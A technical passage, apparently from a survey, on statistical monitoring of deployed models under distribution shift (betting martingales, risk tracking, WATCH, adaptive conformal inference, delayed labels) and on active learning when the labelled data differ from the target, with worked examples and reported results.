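P(wealth ever reaches c times its starting value) ≤ 1/c.

To see why, suppose the bettor starts with one unit and stops as soon as she has 100, and let r be the probability that she ever gets there. Her expected wealth is then at least 100r. A fair game can't raise it above one unit, so r is at most 1%. This bound holds for all time, however often anyone checks the monitor.

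The speed of detection depends on the bets. A bettor who always chooses ε = −1 typically loses about 4% of her wealth per example while nothing changes. After 500 examples without a change, she has less than a billionth of a unit left and would need 74 p-values of 0.05 to raise an alarm, instead of the 13 she would have needed at the start. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) simulated a badly chosen bet that never raised an alarm in 500 runs of 300 observations, although the hypothesis it tested was false. Prinster and colleagues therefore average five strategies, which differ in how readily they move money between the three values of ε. One of the five always splits its money evenly, so its gains and losses cancel and the total wealth never falls below 0.2.

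### Tracking the loss directly

A martingale of this kind can respond to harmless changes as well as harmful ones. Podkopaev and Ramdas give an example in which one class falls from 70% to 30% of cases, but a model that separates the classes well keeps working. They would rather monitor the model's risk, the expected value of a loss such as the error rate. Their method raises an alarm when

lower bound on the target risk > upper bound on the source risk + tolerance.

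The lower bound has to hold at all times simultaneously, and techniques related to the betting argument produce such a bound. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the two bounds' error probabilities. The method assumes the loss is bounded and the examples are independent, but it allows any kind of shift, including concept shift.

Suppose a model's error rate on the source is 10%, the upper bound on that rate is 12.5%, and the tolerance is five points. (In one simulation, 1,000 source examples gave a margin of about 2.5 points.) The monitor then reports an increase only when the lower bound on the target error rate exceeds 17.5%. If the true target rate is 16%, the six-point increase is larger than the tolerance, but the monitor will almost never report it, because a valid lower bound rarely exceeds the true rate. More source labels would tighten the upper bound,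 so the monitor could detect smaller increases.

When the target drifts, the method tracks the average risk since deployment, which dilutes late changes. If the error rate stays at 10% for 1,000 examples and then jumps to 30%, the average takes another 600 examples to reach 17.5%. Starting a new test at every step avoids the dilution, but the computation grows with the square of the number of steps. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected detection delay of a related detector is shorter when the loss rises more.

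In tests on corrupted images, the alarms were not what a person would expect. Of three corruptions of handwritten digits, only moving the digit within the picture consistently raised the error rate by more than the ten-point tolerance, although it looks the mildest. When Podkopaev and Ramdas added fog to everyday photographs, only the heaviest of three levels consistently reduced the coverage of prediction sets by more than five points.

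### WATCH: a monitor that adapts to mild shifts

WATCH also uses betting, but it tests a different hypothesis, namely that labels still depend on inputs in the same way and that the estimated density ratio is correct. Its p-values use the weights from weighted conformal prediction instead of equal weights of 1/(n + 1).

The earlier weights were 0.5 for errors 1 to 6 and 2 for errors 7 to 9. If a new input also has a weight of 2 and produces an error of 8.5, its p-value is (2 + 2u)/11, which is between 0.18 and 0.36. Without weights, it would be between 0.1 and 0.2. Large errors are less surprising when the inputs that produce them have become more common, so the bettor earns less from them.

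A second martingale monitors the inputs alone, using a score based on each input's nearest neighbours. Until this martingale crosses a threshold, the main monitor uses equal weights. After that, a classifier estimates the density ratio and updates the estimate as inputs arrive.

Prinster and colleagues illustrate the combination with simulated data on sepsis, a life-threatening infection, where a model predicts a patient's risk from age.

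| Change in the patients | Input monitor | Main monitor | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| More young adults | Fires | Stays quiet | Mild covariate shift |
| Patients much older than in the training data | Fires | Fires | Extreme covariate shift |
| A new microbe that is especially severe in children | Stays quiet | Fires | Concept shift |

Reweighting is enough for young adults, because they are common in the training data and their risk is easy to predict. For the much older patients, there are too few labels to reweight. It matters which kind of shift has occurred, because an extreme covariate shift calls for labels from the new patients, while after a concept shift some of the old labels may be misleading too. New labels could be used to retrain the model or build an audit model.

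The rule works best when only one thing changes. If the new microbe also brings more children into hospital, both monitors raise an alarm, and the rule classifies the change as extreme covariate shift even though the relation between input and label has changed. An input monitor that hasn't raised an alarm may also just be slow to detect a shift.

Whether a shift counts as extreme depends partly on the classifier used to estimate the density ratio. In one simulation, the main monitor raised an alarm when logistic regression could not learn the ratio, but not when a neural network adapted to the same shift. Ville's inequality doesn't limit alarms caused by an incorrect ratio, because the hypothesis being tested assumes the ratio is correct.

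When a new input's share of the weight is large enough to make its interval infinite, WATCH sets u to 0, which lowers the p-value and raises the chance of an alarm. This deliberately makes the p-values non-uniform, so Ville's inequality doesn't apply in these cases either.

### Delays and false alarms on real data

Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on three tabular datasets (medical spending, bicycle rentals and superconductors), with 200 runs each. In the medical data, they simulated a harmless shift towards younger and better-educated patients after the 500th of 3,000 cases. The unweighted martingale raised an alarm even though coverage of the ordinary intervals rose. The weighted martingale stayed below its alarm threshold, and its intervals became narrower while keeping their target coverage of 90%.

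The experiments created harmful concept shifts by changing the labels as a function of selected inputs, starting 100 cases after deployment. The table shows the average number of cases between the change and the alarm. Risk tracking monitored how often the same weighted intervals missed the true label, with a tolerance of zero.

| Dataset | Weighted martingale | Unweighted martingale | Risk tracking | Weighted martingale, restarted | Risk tracking, restarted |
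|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 115 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 192 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

In theory, the first three methods have at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The restarted versions, which start a new bettor or a new test at every step, will eventually raise one, but only after at least 20,000 cases on average. The restarted martingale is the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which adds up the wealth of all the bettors.

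Weighting did not slow the martingale, and under the stricter guarantee the weighted and unweighted versions were both at least three times as fast as risk tracking. With restarts, the martingale was clearly faster only on the superconductor data, and the two methods were about equal on the bicycle data. The martingale still needed far less computation. In a separate timing test, it ran in under a second, while risk tracking took 82 to 216 seconds.

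The martingale is faster partly because it tests a stricter hypothesis. It uses the rank of every error, while the risk tracker only records whether an interval missed and must also allow for uncertainty about the source. But the martingale can also raise an alarm when a concept shift makes the errors smaller. Someone deciding whether to withdraw a model would probably want to know its risk, even if that takes longer.

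On corrupted images, the weighted martingale raised about a third as many unnecessary alarms as the unweighted one (7.3 versus 25.4 on handwritten digits, and 12.2 versus 34.3 on mildly corrupted photographs). It missed slightly more of the mild corruptions and slightly fewer of the severe ones. The comparison is not quite fair, because Prinster and colleagues mixed some corrupted images into the weighted martingale's validation data to help it estimate the weights.

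### A correction to the guarantee

The first four versions of the paper claimed that the weighted p-values are independent for any data distribution if the weights are correct. The fifth version withdraws this claim and adds an assumption called bag sufficiency, which requires that the next observation depend on the past only through the collection of earlier values, not their order. Prinster and colleagues say they found the gap after using Claude Opus 5, a language model, to review the theory.

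Their counterexample has three observations, each 0 or 1. The first two are fair coin tosses. If they are equal, the third is also a fair toss. If they differ, the third equals the second. With exact weights, each p-value is still uniform on its own. But the second p-value carries information about the order of the first two observations, which helps to predict the third. When the second p-value is below 0.5, the third p-value averages 5/12 instead of 1/2. A bettor who knows this can choose ε = −1 and multiply her wealth by 1.5 − 5/12 = 13/12 on average, although the hypothesis is true. The game is no longer fair, so Ville's inequality does not apply.

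Examples are independent under WATCH's covariate-shift hypothesis, so the hypothesis satisfies the new assumption and the experiments remain valid. The new assumption would usually fail for a series of readings from one patient, where each reading depends on the previous one.

To save computation, the implementation of WATCH stops adding examples to the calibration set once it begins to adapt. Later p-values then share the same calibration errors, so they aren't independent. According to the appendix, the guarantee needs either a fresh calibration set for each new case or one large enough to match the true distribution of errors exactly. With a finite, fixed set, sampling error alone could make the bettor's wealth grow, so the 1% limit on false alarms is only approximate.

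### Adjusting the intervals after each miss

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the intervals instead of raising an alarm. Their method builds each interval at a working error level αₜ and updates it when the label arrives:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

where errₜ is 1 if the interval missed and 0 if it covered the label. With a target of α = 0.1 and the step size γ = 0.005 that they used, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045 and widens the next interval. Each success raises αₜ by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel one miss.

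The long-run guarantee needs no assumption about the data. If αₜ falls below 0, the interval is infinite and can't miss, so αₜ rises again. If αₜ exceeds 1, the interval is empty and must miss, so αₜ falls. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. After T steps, its total change is γ times the difference between αT and the number of misses, so that difference cannot grow without limit. This gives

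|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

With a starting value of α₁ = 0.1, the bound on the deviation is 181/T. This is about 18 percentage points after 1,000 steps and falls to one point after 18,100 steps, or about 72 years of daily stock prices.

The method did much better than this in practice. Gibbs and Candès predicted the volatility of 12 stocks and found that coverage, averaged over two-year windows, stayed close to 90%. For Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, the adaptive intervals maintained coverage while intervals with a fixed error level did not. Coverage varied much more when they used the raw error as the nonconformity score instead of the error relative to the predicted volatility.

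Long-run coverage doesn't guarantee coverage on a particular day or for a particular group of patients. Intervals that are infinite nine times out of ten and empty the tenth time are useless, yet they have exactly 90% long-run coverage. Misses can also cluster. If αₜ is 0.1 when a severe shift begins, there can be 23 misses in a row before αₜ falls below 0. A step size of 0.05 would reduce this to three, but αₜ would fluctuate much more in stable periods. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the long-run guarantee as weaker than those of other conformal methods. Gibbs and Candès prove that coverage at a typical step is close to the target when the data drift slowly, but only under a simplified model of the drift.

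Adaptive intervals can also hide a failing model. As its errors grow, the intervals widen and coverage returns to 90%, so anyone using this method should monitor interval width as well.

### When labels come late or never

The main practical objection to these methods is that they need true labels. A hospital may learn within days whether a patient had sepsis, but a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) points out that labels are usually unavailable when a detector has to decide whether a shift has occurred. Of the monitors described here, only WATCH's input monitor works without labels, and it cannot detect a pure concept shift.

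Gibbs and Candès left delayed labels as an open problem. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) analyses what happens when every label arrives τ steps late. The update links αₜ to αₜ₊τ, which splits the process into τ separate sequences. With a delay of five steps, the first result affects only the 6th interval, then the 11th, and so on. Each sequence still has the long-run guarantee but gets only one update every τ steps. A delay of ten steps therefore makes the bound about ten times as large, and a severe shift could cause 230 consecutive misses instead of 23.

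How much a delay matters depends on how long past errors stay informative. El Halabi and Brandt divide the delay by the time it takes for the dependence between errors to fade. In their simulations, this ratio explained the quality of the intervals well when each error depended on the previous one in a simple way, but less well when calm and volatile periods alternated. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) handles delays by running several copies of its algorithm in rotation. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) also allows for labels that never arrive, although its experiments only use a delay of one round.

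A betting monitor can also tolerate late labels. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proves that it keeps its false-alarm guarantee if it bets in the order in which labels arrive and the delays do not depend on the outcomes. Loans violate the second condition, because a default can appear within months while full repayment takes years. The first labels to arrive would all be defaults, and the monitor could raise an alarm even if the model were as accurate as before.

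Other methods replace the missing labels with estimates. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) tracks estimated errors instead of true ones and calibrates a threshold to control false alarms. It reports good results under several types of shift, but a pure concept shift would leave the estimated errors unchanged. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) monitors proxy indicators until the labels arrive. It checks them daily against fixed thresholds and leaves formal control of false alarms to future work, so repeated testing remains a problem.

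The most convincing reply is to keep collecting a few true labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) extends risk tracking in this way. A second model, such as a language model, labels many unlabelled cases, and a small sample with true labels is used to correct its bias. Suppose the second model's labels give the deployed model an error rate of 12% on the unlabelled cases and 11% on the small sample, where the true labels give 15%. The corrected estimate is then 12% + (15% − 11%) = 16%.

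This estimate is unbiased and the false-alarm guarantee holds however poor the second model is. A poor second model adds noise, so the method uses past data to adjust how much it relies on the synthetic labels. The corrected estimates can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1, which loosens the bounds, so the synthetic labels help only if they reduce the variance enough to make up for this. Zhang and colleagues report more accurate and timely monitoring than with existing methods in tests on image classification, language models and telecommunications.

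The guarantee requires the labelled cases to be a random sample of the current target distribution, even though it is called assumption-free. A hospital that tests only patients who look ill would therefore also have to test some who look healthy.

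## Choosing which data to label

Audits and monitors work better with labels from the target distribution, but obtaining a label can take an expert's time or require an invasive medical test. Active learning tries to get more out of a fixed labelling budget by using the model's predictions to choose which examples an expert should label next.

### From a pool to a labelled set

In pool-based active learning, the learner starts with a large pool of unlabelled inputs and few or no labels, then repeats four steps:

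1. Fit a model to the labelled examples.
2. Give each unlabelled input in the pool a score.
3. Ask an expert to label the input with the highest score, or a batch of high-scoring inputs.
4. Add the new labels to the training data.

The acquisition rule determines the score in step 2. The most common rule, uncertainty sampling, picks the input whose label the model is least sure of. This can be the input whose predicted probabilities have the highest entropy, or the one with the smallest margin between its two largest probabilities. Both measures rank inputs the same way when there are two classes, but they can disagree when there are three. For example, margin sampling picks an input with probabilities of 50%, 49% and 1% (margin 0.01, entropy 1.07 bits) over one with 40%, 30% and 30% (margin 0.10, entropy 1.57 bits), while entropy sampling picks the second input.

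Either way, the labelled examples stop resembling the pool. In the two-group population, suppose a well-calibrated model has 95% confidence on group A and 70% on group B, and that training on new labels does not change these figures much. If 200 of the 1,000 inputs in the pool are from B, uncertainty sampling selects all 200 of them before any from A. The model is right on about 70% of those 200 inputs but on 90% of the pool. The labelled set is the source and the pool is the target, and the source contains no inputs from A.

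Krishnan, Sinha and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Sampling Bias and Improving Robustness in Active Learning*, measure part of this shift by dividing the entropy of the class frequencies in the labelled set by the entropy of equal frequencies, then subtracting the result from 1. A two-class set split 90/10 scores 0.53. Because the measure compares the labelled set with a balanced set rather than with the pool, even a random sample from an unbalanced pool scores as biased. The measure also misses any shift within a class.

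### A boundary in the wrong place

*Shift-Pessimistic Active Learning Using Robust Bias-Aware Prediction* (Liu, Reyzin and Ziebart, 2015) shows how this shift can mislead an active learner. Logistic regression fits the paper's two-dimensional dataset fairly well when trained on every label. But the active learner starts with one label, and its second is a noisy one from the bottom-left corner. The model places the class boundary between these two points and extends it across the whole dataset. Uncertainty sampling then keeps requesting labels along this false boundary, because the model's predictions are confident everywhere else. After ten labels, the model still makes confident but wrong predictions for much of the data.

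In a one-dimensional version, suppose inputs run from 0 to 100 and the true label is "yes" above 50. The learner has a correct "no" at 10 and a noisy "yes" at 0. Logistic regression gives "yes" a probability of 90% at 0 and 10% at 10, which puts the boundary at 5. At 80, the model's log-odds for "yes" are −33, so its entropy is practically zero, but its loss on the true label, "yes", is 48 bits.

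The robust predictor multiplies the log-odds by the source-to-target ratio, which here measures how common labelled examples are around an input compared with pool examples. The table keeps the same log-odds and uses assumed ratios of 5 near the two labelled examples and 0.01 far from them.

| Input | Ratio | Chance of "yes", logistic regression | Chance of "yes", robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 39% | 10% |
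| 80 | 0.01 | About 0% | 42% |

Of these two inputs, uncertainty sampling picks 6 with logistic regression and 80 with the robust predictor. The label at 80 would contradict the false boundary, while the label at 6 would only move it slightly.

Practitioners could already limit the damage by labeling a random set first, or by letting the learner choose only from a small random subset of the pool, such as ten inputs. Liu and colleagues object that these fixes work by making active learning more like random sampling, which also gives up some of active learning's possible benefit.

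### The argument for pessimism

Liu and colleagues want to correct the model's confidence instead. Their argument has five steps:

1. The learner chooses examples by their inputs alone, so the labelled set differs from the pool only by covariate shift.
2. An ordinary model makes confident predictions in parts of the pool where it has no labels.
3. Its entropy on the pool therefore doesn't limit its loss there.
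4. The robust predictor's entropy does limit its loss, provided the true label distribution satisfies the constraints taken from the labelled data.
5. So an acquisition rule that efficiently reduces the robust predictor's entropy also efficiently reduces its loss.

If the expert labels every example on request, it is reasonable to assume that selection depends only on the input. This assumption fails if a radiologist skips the scans she finds ambiguous, or if patients who feel better decline a biopsy, because whether an example enters the data then depends on its label. Earlier labels also influence which examples are chosen later. This is compatible with covariate shift, but the labelled examples are no longer independent draws.

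Confidence far from the labeled data does harm only when the model extrapolates wrongly. On one of the four datasets that Liu and colleagues tested, on proteins in *E. coli* bacteria, the early patterns held across the pool and ordinary active learning didn't have this problem. Since there is no way to know this in advance, the third step still holds. A model's entropy is calculated from its predictions, and nothing guarantees that those predictions match the labels it hasn't seen.

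Importance weighting doesn't solve the problem, because its error bounds require the squared density ratio to have a finite average over the source distribution. This condition can fail when uncertainty sampling leaves whole regions without labels. Liu and colleagues note that even when the average is finite, the bound can be worse than the loss of a uniform guess.

With few labels, the robust predictor's constraints need a lot of slack for sampling error. Liu and colleagues set the slack at about two standard errors. If five of ten labels are "yes", the constraint allows any share of "yes" labels between 18% and 82%. The usual formula for the standard error also assumes independent draws, but an active learner's draws aren't independent.

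The bound also depends on the density estimate. Liu and colleagues spread a Gaussian bump around each labelled input to estimate how common labelled data are nearby. If the bumps are too narrow, every prediction away from the labelled inputs is close to 50%, and if they are too wide, the predictor applies its patterns too far from those inputs and the bound may not hold. For the pool, they avoid estimating the density by giving every known data point equal weight, which works because they only try to predict those points.

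The fifth step is too strong. When the constraints have slack, the entropy is only an upper bound on the loss. The entropy could fall from 0.9 to 0.8 bits while the loss rises from 0.6 to 0.7 without violating the bound.

Uncertainty sampling, which picks the most uncertain input, also doesn't always reduce total entropy the most. Suppose a pool contains one isolated input with an entropy of 1 bit and a cluster of 50 inputs with 0.9 bits each. Uncertainty sampling picks the isolated input, which removes at most 1 bit. Labelling one input in the cluster could lower the entropy of the other 49 by 0.2 bits each, or 9.8 bits in total. Uncertainty sampling will also keep requesting labels in a region where the labels are pure noise, because the entropy there stays at 1 bit.

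### Does the rule just look for empty regions?

With two classes, the rule picks the input for which the log-odds times the ratio is closest to zero. Either factor can make the product small. An outlier at 1,000 in the one-dimensional example would have a ratio of practically zero, so the learner would request its label first, although that label would provide little information about the rest of the pool. A few outliers waste only a few labels. With many features, though, the robust predictor gives almost every input a probability near 50%, so the rule provides little basis for choosing among them.

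Liu and colleagues tested this with a learner that uses the robust predictor but picks the input with the lowest ratio, ignoring the predicted label. It did no better than the same predictor with randomly chosen inputs, so looking for empty regions does not by itself explain the full rule's success, at least on the small datasets they used.

### Twenty labels on four datasets

Liu and colleagues used four public two-class datasets. They split each one 30 times into a pool (80%) and a test set (20%), and tracked results over the first 20 labels. They compared seven methods: logistic regression, importance-weighted logistic regression and the robust predictor, each with uncertainty sampling and with random sampling, plus a learner that used only the density ratio.

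| Dataset | Examples | Features | Loss of ordinary active learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 150 | 4 | Worse than random labels throughout |
| Seed | 210 | 7 | Worse than random labels throughout |
| Banknote | 1,372 | 4 | Worse than random labels for the first 10 |
| *E. coli* | 336 | 8 | Not high at the start |

The failures in the first three rows were all statistically significant, and importance weighting did not prevent them. The robust predictor with uncertainty sampling had a loss below 1 bit, the loss of a uniform guess, from the first labels onwards. Its loss was always lower than or comparable to that of every other method, and it had the highest accuracy for almost every number of labels.

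Part of this success comes from the predictor rather than the choice of labels. The robust predictor generally still beat both kinds of logistic regression when the points to label were chosen at random. The exception was again *E. coli*, where both kinds did better than the robust predictor after 20 random labels. The results also cover only very small labeling budgets and datasets with at most eight features. Liu and colleagues reduced the features further on two datasets before estimating densities. They also had to adjust the slack differently on Banknote and *E. coli*, where the scale of the density ratio was extreme.

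### Aiming at the predictions that matter

Bayesian active learners choose which inputs to label by how much information each label is expected to give. The standard score, BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), measures the expected information about the model's parameters. For a single input, it equals the reducible uncertainty under logarithmic loss. But BALD may count information about parameters that don't affect any prediction the user needs.

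*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) proves that the information labels give about a function can go to infinity while the information they give about the predictions a user needs goes to zero. The proof uses a Gaussian process in which the correlation between function values at distance d is exp(−d²), and the user needs predictions only between 0 and 1. Suppose the learner requests labels at 10, 20 and so on up to 100. At the paper's noise level, each label gives half a bit of information about the function, or 5 bits in total. But the nearest label is 9 units from the region of interest, and the correlation at that distance is e⁻⁸¹, so the labels give practically no information about that region. The paper reaches the limit by adding more labels and spacing them further apart.

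Their alternative is the expected predictive information gain (EPIG):

EPIG(x) = average over target inputs x\* of [entropy of y\* now − expected entropy of y\* after learning the label of x]

where y\* is the unknown label of x\*. Suppose two independent facts are unknown, each with even odds. If the first is true, a typical pool input and the target inputs each have a 90% chance of being "yes"; if it is false, 10%. The second affects only an obscure pool input, whose chance of "yes" is 99% or 1%. BALD gives the obscure input 0.92 bits and the typical one 0.53, so it picks the obscure one. EPIG gives them 0 and 0.32 bits.

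In a simulation with a pool of 100,000 inputs and a budget of 50 labels, BALD did much worse than choosing inputs at random, while EPIG did well. BALD got worse as the pool grew, because a bigger pool contains more extreme inputs. BALD can therefore fail even without a shift between pool and target, because it ignores where the user needs predictions.

Bickford Smith and colleagues also ran three tests on handwritten digits. In the hardest, the user only needs to tell 1s from 7s, but the pool contains all ten digits. EPIG beat BALD and random selection in all three tests, and its lead over BALD was largest in the hardest. EPIG did almost as well when it drew its target inputs from the pool, without knowing the real target distribution.

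However, like any measure of reducible uncertainty, EPIG is only as reliable as the learner's set of plausible models. If those models all extended the false boundary from the one-dimensional example, the input at 80 would score zero, even though its label is the one needed. The robust predictor doesn't have this weakness, but it can't identify which obscure inputs are irrelevant.

*When, Where, How* (Frey, 2026) applies EPIG to tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained on many synthetic tables. They learn a new task from labelled rows supplied with the query, without further training, so adding a hypothetical labelled row shows how that label would change the predictions. Frey's rule, EPIC, does this with every possible label for up to 64 candidates and measures the effect on up to 256 target inputs. A simpler rule, TANN, finds the targets with the most uncertain predictions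 and selects their nearest neighbours in the pool for labelling.

Frey compared ten rules on 20 datasets, with budgets of up to 100 labels and ten runs each. The measure was Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect predictions. At the end of the budget, the average κ was 0.536 with random selection, 0.563 with margin sampling, about 0.57 with TANN and 0.578 with EPIC. The difference between TANN and EPIC was not statistically significant, and TANN needed about an eighth of the computing time.

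For roughly the first 40 labels, the best rule spread its labels across the uncertain half of the pool. On the eight largest datasets, with 1% of the pool labelled, this rule reached 60% of the κ that the model gets from the full pool, while EPIC reached 51%. With 10% labelled, EPIC reached 87% and this rule reached 82%. Frey's explanation is that the model's early predictions are too poor to guide the choice, which is also why Liu and colleagues distrust them.

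But Frey split each dataset at random, so the pool and the target had the same distribution. The experiments show that choosing data with the target in mind can help without a shift. They don't test whether the model's uncertainty remains useful for choosing data when the two distributions differ.

### When the classes have different frequencies

Active learning under label shift has the additional problem that the pool may contain few examples of a class that is common in the target. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Active Learning under Label Shift*, give the example of training a bird classifier for New York with pictures from the web. Their method, MALLS (mediated active learning under label shift), corrects the class frequencies in two stages.

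Suppose 99% of a pool belongs to a common class and 1% to a rare one, while the target is evenly split. If 100 random examples are labeled and weighted to match the target, the single rare example gets a weight of 50, and the effective sample size falls to about 4. Adding 98 rare examples would balance the data without weights. If instead the source is balanced and the target is split 99/1, matching the target by adding examples would take 4,900 more, but weighting the original 100 still leaves an effective sample size of 51. MALLS therefore first picks examples so that the classes are about equally common, then weights them to match the target frequencies.

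The first stage must use predicted classes because the true ones are unknown before labeling. If a model flags 80% of rare cases and 5% of common ones, only 14% of the flagged inputs in this pool are rare. A batch that is half flagged and half unflagged then contains 7% rare cases instead of the intended 50%. Zhao and colleagues prove an error bound that includes this trade-off. One term grows with the shift corrected by the weights, and another grows with the product of the model's error and the shift corrected by selection.

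In tests on everyday photographs and pictures of birds, adding MALLS to active learners cut the number of labels they needed by up to 60%. The gain grew with the size of the shift, and with almost no shift MALLS did about as well as ordinary active learning. Consistent with the theory, most of the gain came from selection when the pool was unbalanced and from weighting when the target was unbalanced.

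The guarantees apply to a version that processes one example at a time and keeps a separate labelled set for estimating the weights. Most of the experiments use a batch version without one. Both versions assume that each class looks the same in the pool and the target, which may not be true if the pool is web photographs and the target is a local bird survey.

### Filling the gaps in existing records

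Many organisations already have labelled data, but from a biased selection. A hospital knows how a treatment worked only for the patients who received it. Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi (2019), in *The Label Complexity of Active Learning from Observational Data*, assume that the learner knows the probability Q₀(x) that the record contains the label of a case like x. With m logged cases and n new ones, their rule considers labelling a new case only if

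Q₀(x) < 2n/m.

With 10,000 logged and 1,000 new patients, this means patients with less than a 20% chance of having been treated. The learner also keeps a set of all classifiers that could still be the best one, and requests a label only if their predictions for the patient differ. Unlike a rule based only on where data is missing, this one skips empty regions where the classifiers already agree.

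The new labels also make the weights less extreme. A logged patient with Q₀ = 0.01 normally has a weight of 1/0.01 = 100. Yan and colleagues treat the logged and new data as one mixture, so the weight becomes 11,000/(10,000 × 0.01 + 1,000) = 10. The learner drops examples whose weights are still above a limit, which rises as the data grow. This adds some bias but reduces variance.

Yan and colleagues prove an error bound of the same order as if the expert had labelled every new case. Their upper bound on the number of labels needed is lower than the earlier method's, but their method may not need fewer labels on a given dataset. The theory also assumes that treatment depends only on what x records. If doctors also went by how ill a patient looked, these weights can't correct the resulting bias in the logged outcomes.

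### Labels that teach a model when to abstain

A classifier that can pass hard cases to a person needs confidence scores that separate its errors from its correct answers. In *ASPEST*, Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2023) study how to achieve this with a small number of target labels. They found that uncertainty sampling raises accuracy but leaves the model overconfident in some of its errors, while spreading the labels widely avoids overconfidence but results in lower accuracy.

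The method starts with five copies of a source-trained network. It averages their predictions, including those from earlier stages of training, and requests labels for the target inputs with the smallest margins. It retrains on these labels and the source data, then trains on some of its own predictions with at least 90% confidence. For these, it uses the predicted probabilities instead of rounding them to hard labels, which limits overconfidence if the predictions are wrong. It repeats the labeling and training for ten rounds.

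In the most extreme test, a network trained on handwritten digits classified house numbers in photographs with only 25% accuracy. With 1,000 labeled house-number images, margin sampling raised accuracy to 82% and ASPEST raised it to 89%. With ASPEST, the network could make predictions for about 95% of cases, and 90% of those predictions were correct.

The table gives results on three other datasets with 500 target labels. The score is accuracy in per cent, averaged over different shares of cases that the model answers.

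| Model and labels | DomainNet (images) | Amazon (text) | Otto (tables) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, random labels | 63.3 | 72.7 | 84.5 |
| One network, margin sampling | 64.4 | 73.3 | 85.6 |
| Five networks, random labels | 67.6 | 76.2 | 86.8 |
| Five networks, margin sampling | 68.9 | 76.2 | 87.9 |
| ASPEST | 71.6 | 77.7 | 88.3 |

On all three datasets, using five networks instead of one improved the score more than using margin sampling instead of random sampling. ASPEST also chooses by margin, so its lead over five networks with margin sampling comes from how it trains. With only 100 labels on the house-number dataset, ASPEST scored 88.8, but without training on its own predictions it scored 78.1, slightly below the five networks' 78.6. Someone with a fixed budget might therefore want to improve the model before improving the rule for choosing which data to label.

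### Is it better than choosing at random?

In 2021, Krishnan and colleagues found that every selection rule they tried on three image datasets gave higher accuracy than labeling randomly chosen examples. More recent comparisons have had mixed results.

*probly* (2026) presents a software library for uncertainty estimation and broadly compares methods for choosing which data to label. On tabular data, no method beat margin sampling with the basic model, and most didn't even beat labeling randomly chosen points with that model. Ensembles did better in other tests, but mainly because they predict better, as in the ASPEST table. With randomly chosen points, they matched the basic model with margin sampling. Total uncertainty also worked at least as well as reducible uncertainty, which is surprising because more labels can lower only the reducible part. The suggested explanation is that noise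 is often highest near a class boundary, where labels are useful.

Uncertainty sampling has had mixed results in experiments with a real shift. *When Active Learning Fails, Uncalibrated Out of Distribution Uncertainty Quantification Might Be the Problem* (2025) used models that predict the energy needed to form a material, and added labels from a kind of material absent from the original training data. For random forests and boosted trees, choosing which data to label at random worked as well as or better than choosing the data with the highest uncertainty. *Active transfer learning for structural health monitoring* (2025) tested uncertainty sampling on a monitoring model that had to adapt to changing temperatures, and performance rose faster and ended higher than with random sampling.

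The size of the benefit varies with the selection rule. In one comparison, *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025) reports a final accuracy of 61.9% with random selection, 62.8% with BALD, 63.4% with margin sampling and 64.6% with BADGE, a rule that combines uncertainty with diversity. BADGE reached 60.5% halfway through the labelling rounds, while random selection took three-quarters of them to reach 60.4%. BADGE therefore needed about a third fewer labels to reach that level, even though its final accuracy was less than three points higher.

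Choosing which examples to label might help pretrained models less, because they have already learned a good deal about the inputs. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested this for language models that learn from pairs of answers ranked by preference. Its selection rule, which chose pairs by the model's uncertainty and then by the gap between the answers' estimated rewards, had trouble improving on random pairs. Selection worked better for the tabular models in Frey's experiments, where EPIC needed a median of 63% of the labels to match random selection with the full budget. But κ on a single dataset often varied by about 0.05 between runs, slightly more than EPIC's average gain of 0.042, so a team that labels its data once may not see the benefit.

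Published gains may also be larger than a new user can expect. *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning* (2025) argues that uncertainty sampling benefits disproportionately from well-tuned training settings, and that a real project can't tune them without buying many more labels. A team also needs labelled data to find out which selection rule works. If it spends part of its labelling budget on a random sample of the target data, it can use that sample to compare the models the rules produce and, later, to monitor the model it chooses.

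## Valid uncertainty when the learner chose its own data

The weighted intervals described so far assume that the labelled data had no influence on the target distribution. Active learning and protein design both break this assumption. For example, a protein engineer measures the brightness of some variants, fits a model to the results, and uses it to propose a new variant that should be brighter than any of them. *Is novelty predictable?* (Fannjiang and Listgarten, 2023) describes her dilemma, which is that new property values lie away from the training data, where she can trust the model least.

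Choosing the candidates with the highest predictions also tends to select ones the model overestimates. Suppose 100 candidates are equally bright, and the model's predictions have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The prediction for a randomly chosen candidate is off by 0.08 on average. But the candidate with the highest prediction is overestimated by about 0.25, because it is the one with the largest positive error.

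### When the target depends on the labels

Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, define feedback covariate shift in three steps:

1. The n labelled examples are independent draws from the source.
2. A fixed rule turns this data set D, ignoring its order, into a distribution q(x; D) for the next input.
3. The next input comes from q(x; D), and its label follows the same relation as before.

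Ordinary covariate shift is the special case in which q is the same for every D. In protein design the third step is reasonable, because a sequence's brightness does not depend on how the sequence was chosen.

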